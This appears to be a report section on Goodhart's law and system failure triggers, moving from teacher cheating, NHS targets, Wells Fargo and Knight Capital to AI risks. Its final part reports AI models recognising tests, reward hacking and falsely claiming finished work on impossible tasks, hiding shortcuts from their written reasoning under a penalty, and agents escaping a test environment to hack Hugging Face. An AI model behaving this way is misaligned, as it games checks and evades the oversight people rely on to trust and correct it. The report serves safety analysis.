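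Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that an observed pattern may have been real, but that it depended on the institutions in force when people collected the data.

The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues that Goodhart can't have opposed targets in general, because he advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting.

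In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some he had not committed. These deals made the figure less accurate and led courts to give lighter sentences to burglars who confessed to more crimes.

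### Why a bonus can widen the gap

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic model of this problem. A worker divides attention among several tasks, and the employer sees only an imperfect signal of the results, x. The employer pays αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus per point of x. A larger α increases effort when there is only one task, but when there are several it also shifts effort towards whatever affects x.

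Suppose a teacher finds an hour of teaching basic skills exactly as tiring as an hour of teaching reasoning, but the test measures only basic skills. Any bonus for test scores then makes the hour on basic skills worth more, and a teacher who responds only to pay will stop teaching reasoning. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when an unmeasured task is essential and competes with a measured one in this way, the best contract is a fixed salary with no bonus. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus because they enjoy it up to a point. The case for a bonus is stronger if the tasks help each other, for example if teaching arithmetic makes it easier to teach reasoning.

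Workers may also manipulate the measure. Suppose a teacher has 40 hours to divide between teaching and inflating scores. Each hour of teaching adds one point of learning and one point to the score. Spending g hours on inflation adds 8√g points to the score and nothing to learning. The teacher uses the easiest tricks first, so the first hour of inflation adds 8 points but the fourth adds only about 2.

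The teacher values each point of learning at a, because she cares about her pupils, and receives a bonus of b for each point of score. Shifting time from teaching to inflation costs her a + b per hour. It earns her b × 4/√g per hour, since 4/√g is the rate at which further inflation adds points. She stops when the two are equal:

b × 4/√g = a + b, which gives g = 16 / (1 + a/b)²

| Bonus per point (b) | Hours spent on inflation | Learning | Score | Gap |
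|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Equal to a | 4 | 36 | 52 | 16 |
| Three times a | 9 | 31 | 55 | 24 |

A head teacher who looked only at scores would think that the larger bonus had worked better, although pupils learned least under it.

Gaming does not prove that a target has failed, because a bonus can also make people work harder. The example excluded this by fixing hours at 40. If the bonus equalled a and led the teacher to teach for six more hours, learning would rise to 42 and the score to 58. Pupils would learn more than they did without a bonus, even though the score overstated their learning by 16 points.

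In this example, if checks halved the points from each trick, a teacher with 40 hours and a bonus equal to *a* would spend one hour on inflation instead of four, and the gap would fall from 16 points to 4.

### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers and administrators who cheated on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, which Chicago's public schools gave every spring. They used each pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000 to rank classrooms on two kinds of evidence.

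One sign of cheating was a jump in a class's scores that lasted only one year. Such a gain tends to vanish the next year because it did not come from learning. The other sign was suspicious answers, such as an improbable block of identical answers to consecutive questions, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Suspicious answers and odd score patterns can each have an innocent explanation. In most classrooms, the two were almost unrelated, but the frequency of odd score patterns jumped among classrooms with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt projected the weak relationship in ordinary classrooms onto the most suspicious ones and attributed any odd score patterns beyond that projection to cheating. They estimated that cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year on one or more of the four tests.

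The true share was probably higher. The researchers tested their method by altering answers themselves, and it missed over 40% of classes in which they had corrected six answers for half the pupils. It found no cheating in imaginary classes made up of randomly chosen pupils.

A retest in 2002 provided better evidence. The school system let Jacob and Levitt choose more than 100 classrooms to take another version of the test a few weeks after the original, under conditions that prevented cheating. In reading, the classes they most suspected had gained 28.8 points since the previous year, compared with a city average of 14.3. On the retest, their gain was only 12.6 points. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, with 20.6 points on the original test and 21.1 on the retest. The researchers had sorted the classes before seeing the retest results, so they could not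 have fitted their method to those results.

Until 1996, teachers and parents mainly used the scores to see how children were doing. The school system then began placing schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. It also required pupils in three grades to reach a minimum score before they could move up. Cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or high-achieving ones, which were unlikely to be affected by either policy. For a class one standard deviation below average, the two policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.1%. A class affected by both would have been about twice as likely to cheat.

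The stakes were not extreme. The school system could close a failing school and dismiss or reassign its staff, but it did not do this to any elementary school on probation in those years. The rule on promoting students to the next grade did not directly affect teachers' pay.

Opportunity also mattered. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have had to deal with two sets of correct answers. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat than those who swapped classes.

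### Targets in English hospitals

In England's National Health Service (NHS), gaming and real improvement occurred together. From 2001, the government published a yearly star rating for each NHS organisation, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this a regime of "targets and terror".

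The reported results were impressive. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody on England's waiting lists had waited over a year for planned hospital treatment. In Scotland, which had no such regime, 10% of those on waiting lists had waited that long.

However, Bevan and Hood also collected many examples of gaming:

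- A third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times so that they appeared to meet an eight-minute target.
- Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.
- Hospitals had to move emergency patients from trolleys to beds within 12 hours, and some put the trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.
- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

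Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Patients may misremember, but hospitals had a reason to overstate their performance. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the reported improvement was real because nobody systematically audited the data, a gap they call the "audit hole".

Economists later tried to measure the effect of England's waiting-time targets by comparing England with Scotland, because the two had shared a health policy until 1999. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) estimated that the targets cut the share of people waiting more than six months by about 20%, and more than a year by about 60%. They could not detect side effects with these data, so they looked for them in a second paper.

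*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that the average wait had fallen by 13 days. Hospitals treated more patients for planned care, with no apparent decline in emergency care or in the quality of treatment. Some hospitals improved their figures by suspending patients from the waiting list or removing them, but the researchers found no sign that this harmed patients' health. This is good evidence that the waiting-time targets worked overall, although national averages could easily hide a local harm such as the one at the eye clinic.

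The four-hour emergency target seems to have saved lives. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied hospital records from 2011 to 2013. They had no comparable group of hospitals without the target, so they estimated how waiting times would have been distributed without the spike just before four hours. The target shortened waits by 19 minutes for the patients it affected and cut their deaths within 30 days by 14%. Doctors also admitted more patients who then received little treatment on the ward, apparently to meet the target, and this raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%. The estimate assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through were otherwise like the rest, and the researchers could check this only for characteristics in the records.

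Bevan and Hood had listed a similar peak at four hours as a sign of gaming. In the ambulance data, the spike at eight minutes strongly suggested that staff had rewritten the times. In emergency departments, much of the spike seems to have come from staff treating people sooner. A cluster of results just inside a target shows that people responded to the target, but not whether they improved the service or altered the record.

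### Wells Fargo's sales quotas

The American bank Wells Fargo measured the strength of its customer relationships by the number of products each household held. This is reasonable when customers choose the products. But the bank also set sales quotas for branch staff, and some employees opened accounts without customers' permission. A false account took little time to open and counted towards the quota just as a real one did.

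In September 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, published Wells Fargo's own estimates that its staff had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers might not have authorised. Roughly 85,000 of the deposit accounts had incurred fees, totalling about $2 million. The bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to two federal regulators and the city and county of Los Angeles, and in 2020 another $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations.

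A wider review in 2017 covered 165 million accounts and raised the number of possibly unauthorised ones to 3.5 million, or about 2%. The count was deliberately broad, so it may include accounts that customers wanted. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for improper sales practices, but it kept the quotas until October 2016, so new staff faced the same pressure.

### When targets work

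The good and bad cases do not differ consistently in the size of their stakes. Teachers in Chicago cheated although the threat was fairly mild, while waiting times in England fell under rules that could end a manager's career. In 2011–12, hospitals that missed the four-hour target were fined about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. In the model, a larger bonus still widens the gap if nothing else changes, so moderate stakes are sensible where a measure is easy to fake.

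How closely the measure tracks the quality it stands for matters more. A patient who has an operation three months sooner is better off, because the wait was part of the harm, but an extra bank account helps a customer only if the customer wants it.

Audits matter because they make faking harder. The Chicago results support this, since teachers cheated less when the test arrangements made cheating harder. Jacob and Levitt think the kind of security used for American college entrance tests would greatly reduce such cheating at low cost. Bevan and Hood recommend independent checks of the data, unannounced visits and some uncertainty about what inspectors will measure and when. None of these studies compares the same target with and without an audit, so the evidence is indirect.

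Using several measures helps only if they cover what the main one leaves out. The NHS star ratings drew on dozens of indicators, yet Bevan and Hood point out that a top-rated hospital could still have a scandalously poor clinical service. Counting delayed follow-ups would have exposed the problem at the eye clinic, but another measure of how quickly new patients were seen would not. When an important task can't be measured, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable tasks to one employee, who earns a bonus, and the rest to another, who is paid a salary.

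### Adversaries or ordinary users?

People who game a measure act like adversaries because they look for ways to make it fail and repeat whatever works. A measure's accuracy before the stakes rise is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

High stakes are nevertheless closer to use feedback, because the people responding to them don't need the measure to fail. Although an inflated score is a failure of the measure and brings a reward, an honest high score would have brought a Chicago teacher the same reward. The thieves who emptied cryptocurrency wallets, by contrast, could profit only if visitors reached the wrong server. The owner of a measure can also remove the motive by removing the reward, as Wells Fargo eventually did with its quotas, whereas owners have no such control over what a thief can gain.

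The Chicago case also involved reuse, because officials chose to turn a test that informed parents into one that decided the fate of schools. They could have tightened its security first. But the test would have stayed as accurate as before if teachers had not changed their behaviour, so use feedback better explains why it failed. An AI model that learns to game its training score responds to a reward in a similar way.

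An insider may or may not be an adversary. Bevan and Hood distinguish "reactive gamers", who broadly share the aims of the system, from "rational maniacs", who do not. Their example of a rational maniac is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical check on deaths, applied retrospectively, would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think he would probably have kept the number of deaths below the threshold if he had known it.

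## How well the classification holds

The cases so far fit the five classes fairly well, but many of them are famous partly because they make clear stories. Knight Capital's loss on 1 August 2012 is a harder test, because several of the changes that led to it could each be identified as the trigger.

### Knight Capital and the choice of a trigger

Knight was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, traces the loss to software that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

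Knight's router filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. An old function, Power Peg, had done the same, using a counter to stop once the order was filled. Knight left Power Peg on its servers after 2003. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was filled. This latent flaw did no harm for seven years because nothing switched Power Peg on.

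In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code for it to replace an old function called Power Peg. The code repurposed a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. Over several days, staff installed the code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth and nobody checked.

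When the programme opened, seven servers processed the orders correctly. The eighth read the flag the old way and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. While looking for the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started there too. In about 45 minutes, Knight built up unwanted positions of $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, and it lost over $460 million on them.

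People in different jobs would name different triggers, because each would take for granted whatever they could not have altered.

| Who is asking | What they could have altered | What they would call the trigger | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | Whether all eight servers got the code | The missed server | None of the five |
| Programmer | Which flag the new code used | The new meaning of the old flag | Reuse, at first sight |
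| Manager | When Knight joined the programme | The start of trading in the programme | Reuse, since Knight chose to join |

Investigators face the same choice. Nancy Leveson notes in *Engineering a Safer World* that they sometimes trace events backwards until they reach one that somebody could have corrected, and that a draft NASA guideline defined "root cause" this way. Where they stop affects what gets repaired. In 1972 a cargo door opened on a DC-10 over Ontario and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the crew landed safely. The manufacturer blamed a baggage handler and changed the door only so that handlers could not force it shut. Two years later the same failure occurred on a full DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

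Identifying the latent flaw first leaves fewer candidates for the trigger. If the flaw is Power Peg's missing counter, the trigger is whatever first switched Power Peg on, which required both reusing the old flag and failing to install the new code on the eighth server. The old code on that server would probably have stayed idle if the new code had used a new flag, and the old flag would have been harmless if all eight servers had received the new code.

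The speed of the market made delay expensive, at an average of about $10 million a minute, but it was not a trigger, since the market had been just as fast the day before. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but exceeding the limit did not stop the router, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount.

### A sixth class for changes inside the system

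The flag and the missed server were both changes to the router itself, and neither fits any of the five classes. Knight reused the flag, but the reuse class is for a flawed design that its owner moves to a new setting, and nobody meant to use Power Peg again.

New software and new configurations triggered 68% of the outages in Google's sample. Changes in user behaviour (9%), changes by service providers (5%) and capacity management (5%) fit the existing classes, and problems in data-processing pipelines (6%) might. Together, these four triggers account for only a quarter of the outages. Declining performance (5%) and hardware (2%) account for the rest.

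*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found a similar pattern in failure reports from Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Configuration errors caused most of the outages, and they exceeded other causes by the widest margin in outages that hit several regions. *FIRE* (2026) explains that engineers can trace which programs a code change may affect and test those, but a configuration change can alter how a program behaves without being traceable in the same way.

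The classification therefore needs a sixth class, **internal change**, for changes to one part of a system that expose a flaw in another. CrowdStrike's first rule to look for a specific value in the 21st field belongs here too.

Some of the releases in Google's 68% may have introduced new bugs rather than exposed older flaws. Undoing the release would remove a bug it introduced but leave an older flaw in place. Power Peg, for example, would have lacked its counter even if Knight had never reused the flag.

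Internal changes merit a sixth class, although a tighter system boundary could avoid it. If the system is Power Peg alone, the rest of the router is its surroundings, and the new flag looks like a regime shift. But the owner makes most internal changes, knows their dates, can try them on one server first and can often reverse them. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), engineers dealt with 8.9% of incidents by returning to older software and 6.3% by returning to an older configuration. Knight also returned to older software, but this reversed only half of the change because the orders kept their flag.

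### Wear, lost safeguards and lost knowledge

Parts of a system also change without anyone deciding to change them. In 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed off California after a mechanism in its tail failed. The thread had worn out on a nut that moved along a large screw. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* describes how maintenance to prevent and detect this wear became less frequent. In the 1960s the manufacturer recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. Through a series of small extensions, the interval at Alaska grew to about 2,550 hours. The interval between checks for wear grew from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. At the last check, in 1997, the wear was exactly at the limit. A repeat check measured less wear, and the aircraft went back into service with the same parts.

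If the flaw is the worn thread, wear was not a trigger, because it made the flaw itself grow, as the heap grew at Aberfan. But the design was also flawed, because losing one thread could make the aircraft uncontrollable. Greasing and inspections masked that flaw, and their decline was an internal change.

Lost knowledge can be treated similarly. When the pharmacist who corrects labels retires, wrong doses start reaching patients. The retirement is not a triggering condition in ISO's sense, but it plays that role for the pharmacy as a whole.

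Ageing, lost safeguards and lost knowledge therefore don't need classes of their own, but they fit the sixth class awkwardly. At Alaska no single extension was the trigger, so an investigator can use the label to decide what kind of change to look for, but not to work out when it happened.

### Why nobody can say which trigger is commonest

Internal change may be the most common trigger in Google's figures without being the most dangerous, because a trigger's share of failures also depends on how often it occurs. Suppose that in one year a company makes 10,000 software releases, 10 of which cause outages, and expands into five new countries, with outages in two of them. Releases cause 10 of the 12 outages, but each expansion is 400 times as likely to cause one.

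Accident reports can't supply the missing figures because they leave out the times when the same conditions caused no accident. Perrow, quoted in *Barry Turner*, called them "left censored" for this reason. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after sailing with its bow doors open, but Leveson notes that a sister ship had safely made the same crossing with open doors a few years earlier. Without a count of such crossings, nobody can say how dangerous open doors were.

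Larger collections of reports have the same gap. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) gathers 950 public reports of cloud incidents, all of them failures. Atlassian supplied 429 of the reports, so any ranking of triggers would largely reflect what goes wrong at Atlassian.

Definitions also change the totals. Huang and colleagues attribute about 45% of triggers to engineers' errors, but they include undetected old bugs, which this report classes as flaws, not triggers. According to *Hindsight Bias*, a chapter on how people explain system failures, investigators of large, complex systems typically attribute over 70% of critical incidents to "human error". Many of those incidents would also fit under design or maintenance.

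Hindsight makes triggers look more obvious than they were. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, though they now look like a clear warning. The SEC reasonably concluded that monitoring them could have prevented the loss. It does not report how many similar messages arrived on days when nothing went wrong, so it is unclear how hard these were to spot.

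To rank triggers, researchers would have to choose a set of systems in advance and log every release, new setting, jump in use and lost safeguard, including those that did no harm. They would also need to classify them by a fixed rule, ideally without knowing which changes led to failures. Part of this is feasible for internal changes. The system in *FIRE* compares matched machines with and without a change, and keeps records of the trials it excludes. Attacks would be much harder to count, since attackers have no reason to report failed attempts. Gradual losses are also easy to miss. Alaska's technicians never had to record the wear they measured, so a log would have missed it unless someone had asked them for the measurements.

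### Leveson's and Dekker's objection

Leveson and Dekker think looking for triggers is misguided even with good data. In their view, accidents come from a gradual loss of control over safety, and the event that sets one off is almost incidental.

Leveson's main example is the Union Carbide chemical plant at Bhopal, India, where a leak of toxic gas in December 1984 killed at least 2,000 people. Water had entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, which reacts violently with it. India's government blamed a worker who had washed out some pipes without a safety disc to back up the valves. The company's lawyers argued that the cause was sabotage.

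Leveson considers this dispute irrelevant to understanding the accident, writing that if the worker had inserted the disc, "something else would have triggered an accident". Managers had switched off the tank's refrigeration to save money and raised its temperature alarm threshold from 11 °C to 20 °C to match. The water curtain meant to knock down escaping gas reached 40 to 50 feet, but the gas came out at 108 feet. Union Carbide had halved the maintenance and operating staff, and nobody had followed up a safety audit from two years before.

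That is convincing for Bhopal, where a similar leak had occurred a year earlier. Knight is a mixed case. Its general weakness was that nothing would stop its router automatically, which left it vulnerable to almost any software error. In October 2011 one of its trading desks had mistakenly quoted prices from test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight had repaired little beyond that desk's system. But Power Peg needed a particular trigger, and if the programmers had picked another flag, it might have stayed idle until Knight deleted it.

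The selection problem also affects gradual decline. Dekker shows that each extension of the maintenance intervals at Alaska Airlines made sense to the people who approved it, but people rarely study extended intervals that cause no crash. The safety writer Robert Long complains in a 2025 blog post that people see "drift into failure" only after something has gone wrong.

Leveson's approach has a practical advantage, however, because it looks for dangerous states that may exist well before any trigger. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) explains why the company's reliability engineers have adopted her methods. BestHub's summary of the article describes a major outage in 2021. A system that allocates computing resources had received wrong usage figures and set one quota far too low. The cut took effect weeks later and caused the outage. Engineers could have had weeks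 of warning by watching for wrong quotas instead of for the trigger, which came just before the outage.

People who find the trigger can also wrongly think they have finished the diagnosis. *SREGym* (2026) tests AI agents on simulated computer failures, including overloads that persist after their trigger has gone. The agents reliably found the trigger but almost never found the underlying limit on the system's resources, and none worked out how the two interacted.

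A list of triggers is still just as useful for testing, where nothing has failed yet and engineers must decide what to try. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues) describes finding such overloads by testing as infeasible unless engineers first narrow the enormous range of possible conditions, and a list of triggers is one way to start. At Knight, the entry for internal change would have prompted someone to ask which old code still responded to the flag.

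These six classes still need checking against data, because nobody has put them through trials comparable to those used for software triggers. Chillarege and Bassin wrote that establishing a sound set of software triggers takes several years of data collection and trials, and IBM had used their method in about 50 projects.

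## What growing AI capability changes

Replacing an AI model with a more capable one is an internal change to the system, even if the number of users stays the same. The tests, the scoring used in training and the safeguards around the model often date from weaker models, and any of them may have a flaw that those models never exposed.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Developers test a model before release to learn how it will behave afterwards. This works only if the model behaves the same way in both settings.

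Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They measured how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, while guessing would score 0.5. The clue can be as trivial as a file name. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, imagine an AI research agent that saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read it.

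There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. *Why do models task game* reports a related result for DeepSeek v4 Pro, a Chinese model. Whether it games a task depends partly on whether it expects oversight and how capable it thinks the grader is.

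In the earlier model of testing and use, evaluation awareness lowers p, the chance that a test exposes the flaw, but not q, the chance of failure in real use. Suppose an AI model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises no tests, developers need about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the problem. They need about 30,000 if it recognises 90% of tests and about 300,000 if it recognises 99%, and no number is enough if it recognises them all.

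Developers can instead argue that a model isn't capable of scheming, whatever its inclinations. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, tests whether models can work out facts about their own deployment and get round oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully. This argument works well for weak models, but it no longer holds once a model passes. Developers must then rely on how the model behaves in tests, even though it has become better at recognising them.

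This problem has already affected safety reviews. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur (*METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*), METR agreed that the risk was low but was concerned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the evidence.

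### Stronger optimisation finds flaws in the score

Reward hacking, an example of Goodhart's law in training, means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score for a programming task depends on passing tests, a model can raise its score by editing the tests.

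A more capable model can find flaws in the scoring used to train it that a weaker one would almost never reach. Suppose a weak model finds a trick that exploits one of these flaws once in a billion attempts, and training involves 10 million attempts. It then has about a 1% chance of ever finding the trick. With the same scoring, a model 1,000 times as likely to find the trick on each attempt will do so about ten times, and training will reinforce it each time.

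One way to measure reward hacking is to set tasks that no honest method can complete. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

| Impossible task | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen and menus | No warning | 24.0% | 13.3% |
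| Using a computer's screen and menus | Told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Bowkis and colleagues cite a 45% cheating rate for Claude Opus 4.7 on impossible programming tasks, and report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of samples. Rates in ordinary work are probably lower, since cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a broader comparison that the AI security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами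 набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of cases and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

Astra and Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, so greater capability does not have to mean more cheating. Developers can evidently train much of it away. But a low cheating rate in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognises the test, and Gray Swan's figures can't show how much this recognition matters.

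Capability also affects how much harm a single case can do. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. A less capable model might have had the same tendency to cheat but been unable to act on it this way. According to the same article, Anthropic research from August showed that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously elsewhere.

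### A penalty that hid the cheating

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to spot reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally weakened this check in one training run. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning shortcuts there.

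Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's safety documentation, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the solutions associated with reward hacking also became 26% more common. A developer who read only the model's reasoning would have thought that cheating had fallen sharply when it had probably risen.

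If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start of training, 11 of them silent, became 126 by the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%, from 89 to 80. The 61% drop was in words associated with hacking, and it may be larger because the model used fewer of those words for each hack it mentioned.

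This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. In a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the earlier fall. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The penalty masked the flaw, as the pharmacist did by correcting labels by hand, although the pharmacist's corrections also protected patients.

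### Safeguards with the same weaknesses

Developers often use several alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) so that one can work if another fails. This offers less protection if one condition defeats several techniques at once, which would be a common-cause failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far seven techniques share seven "failure modes", defined as conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing.

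The seven conditions are:

- The technique costs more than developers are willing to pay, usually in performance.
- Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly.
- The model starts pretending to be aligned early in its development.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training, for example to write insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in many other areas.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
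- The model applies its alignment training in dangerous ways in new situations.

The table counts how many of these affect each technique, following Dung and Mai's own table.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours those they rate highly | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
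| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter patterns inside the model linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results | 2 |

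The three techniques at the top need few resources and fit easily into current training, but they share five failure modes. Human feedback, for example, stops working when people cannot tell whether an answer is true. Weak-to-strong generalisation avoids that limit in principle, but a sudden jump in capability could leave the weaker supervisor too far behind to help.

A shared weakness limits how much extra safeguards can help, as with the pharmacy's label and chart. If there is a 1% chance that the next model is capable enough to defeat all of a developer's safeguards, the chance that they all fail together is at least 1%, no matter how many the developer uses.

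Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the two clearly share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. Dung and Mai also stress that their analysis is theoretical. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception without failing on the same deceptive model, and counting shared failure modes doesn't measure how likely they are to fail together. Some of the entries are also debatable. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as prone to neither.

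Different pieces of evidence about safety can also share a weakness. Developers increasingly use AI agents for alignment research, and Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that these agents may share training data, methods and even the same underlying model. A hundred studies by such agents could all repeat one mistake. Since training favours work that human reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will also tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

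### Less time for slow flaws to appear

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic, a leading AI company, is now improving its models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025.

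The estimated speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of a combined index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers move faster.

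*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Companies also report different results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development.

Progress was already fast during the period METR used for comparison. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. If Anthropic's models followed that trend and then sped up by another factor of 1.9, they are now improving about 3.6 times as fast as models did before April 2024. This estimate is rough because it combines two different indexes.

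Some flaws, like the workload faults in IBM's operating system, take a long time to show up no matter how fast research moves. Suppose a flaw in a training method takes a year of real use to show up. By then, the developers' newest models would be a year's progress ahead of the model in which it appeared. If research moved twice as fast, they would be ahead by what used to be two years' progress, and every model in between might have the same flaw.

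Faster AI research could also help find flaws sooner. If a rare input is enough to trigger a flaw, AI agents can test many more inputs in a week than people can. They can't do the same for a flaw that depends on users slowly changing their habits, because more computing power doesn't make those habits change faster.

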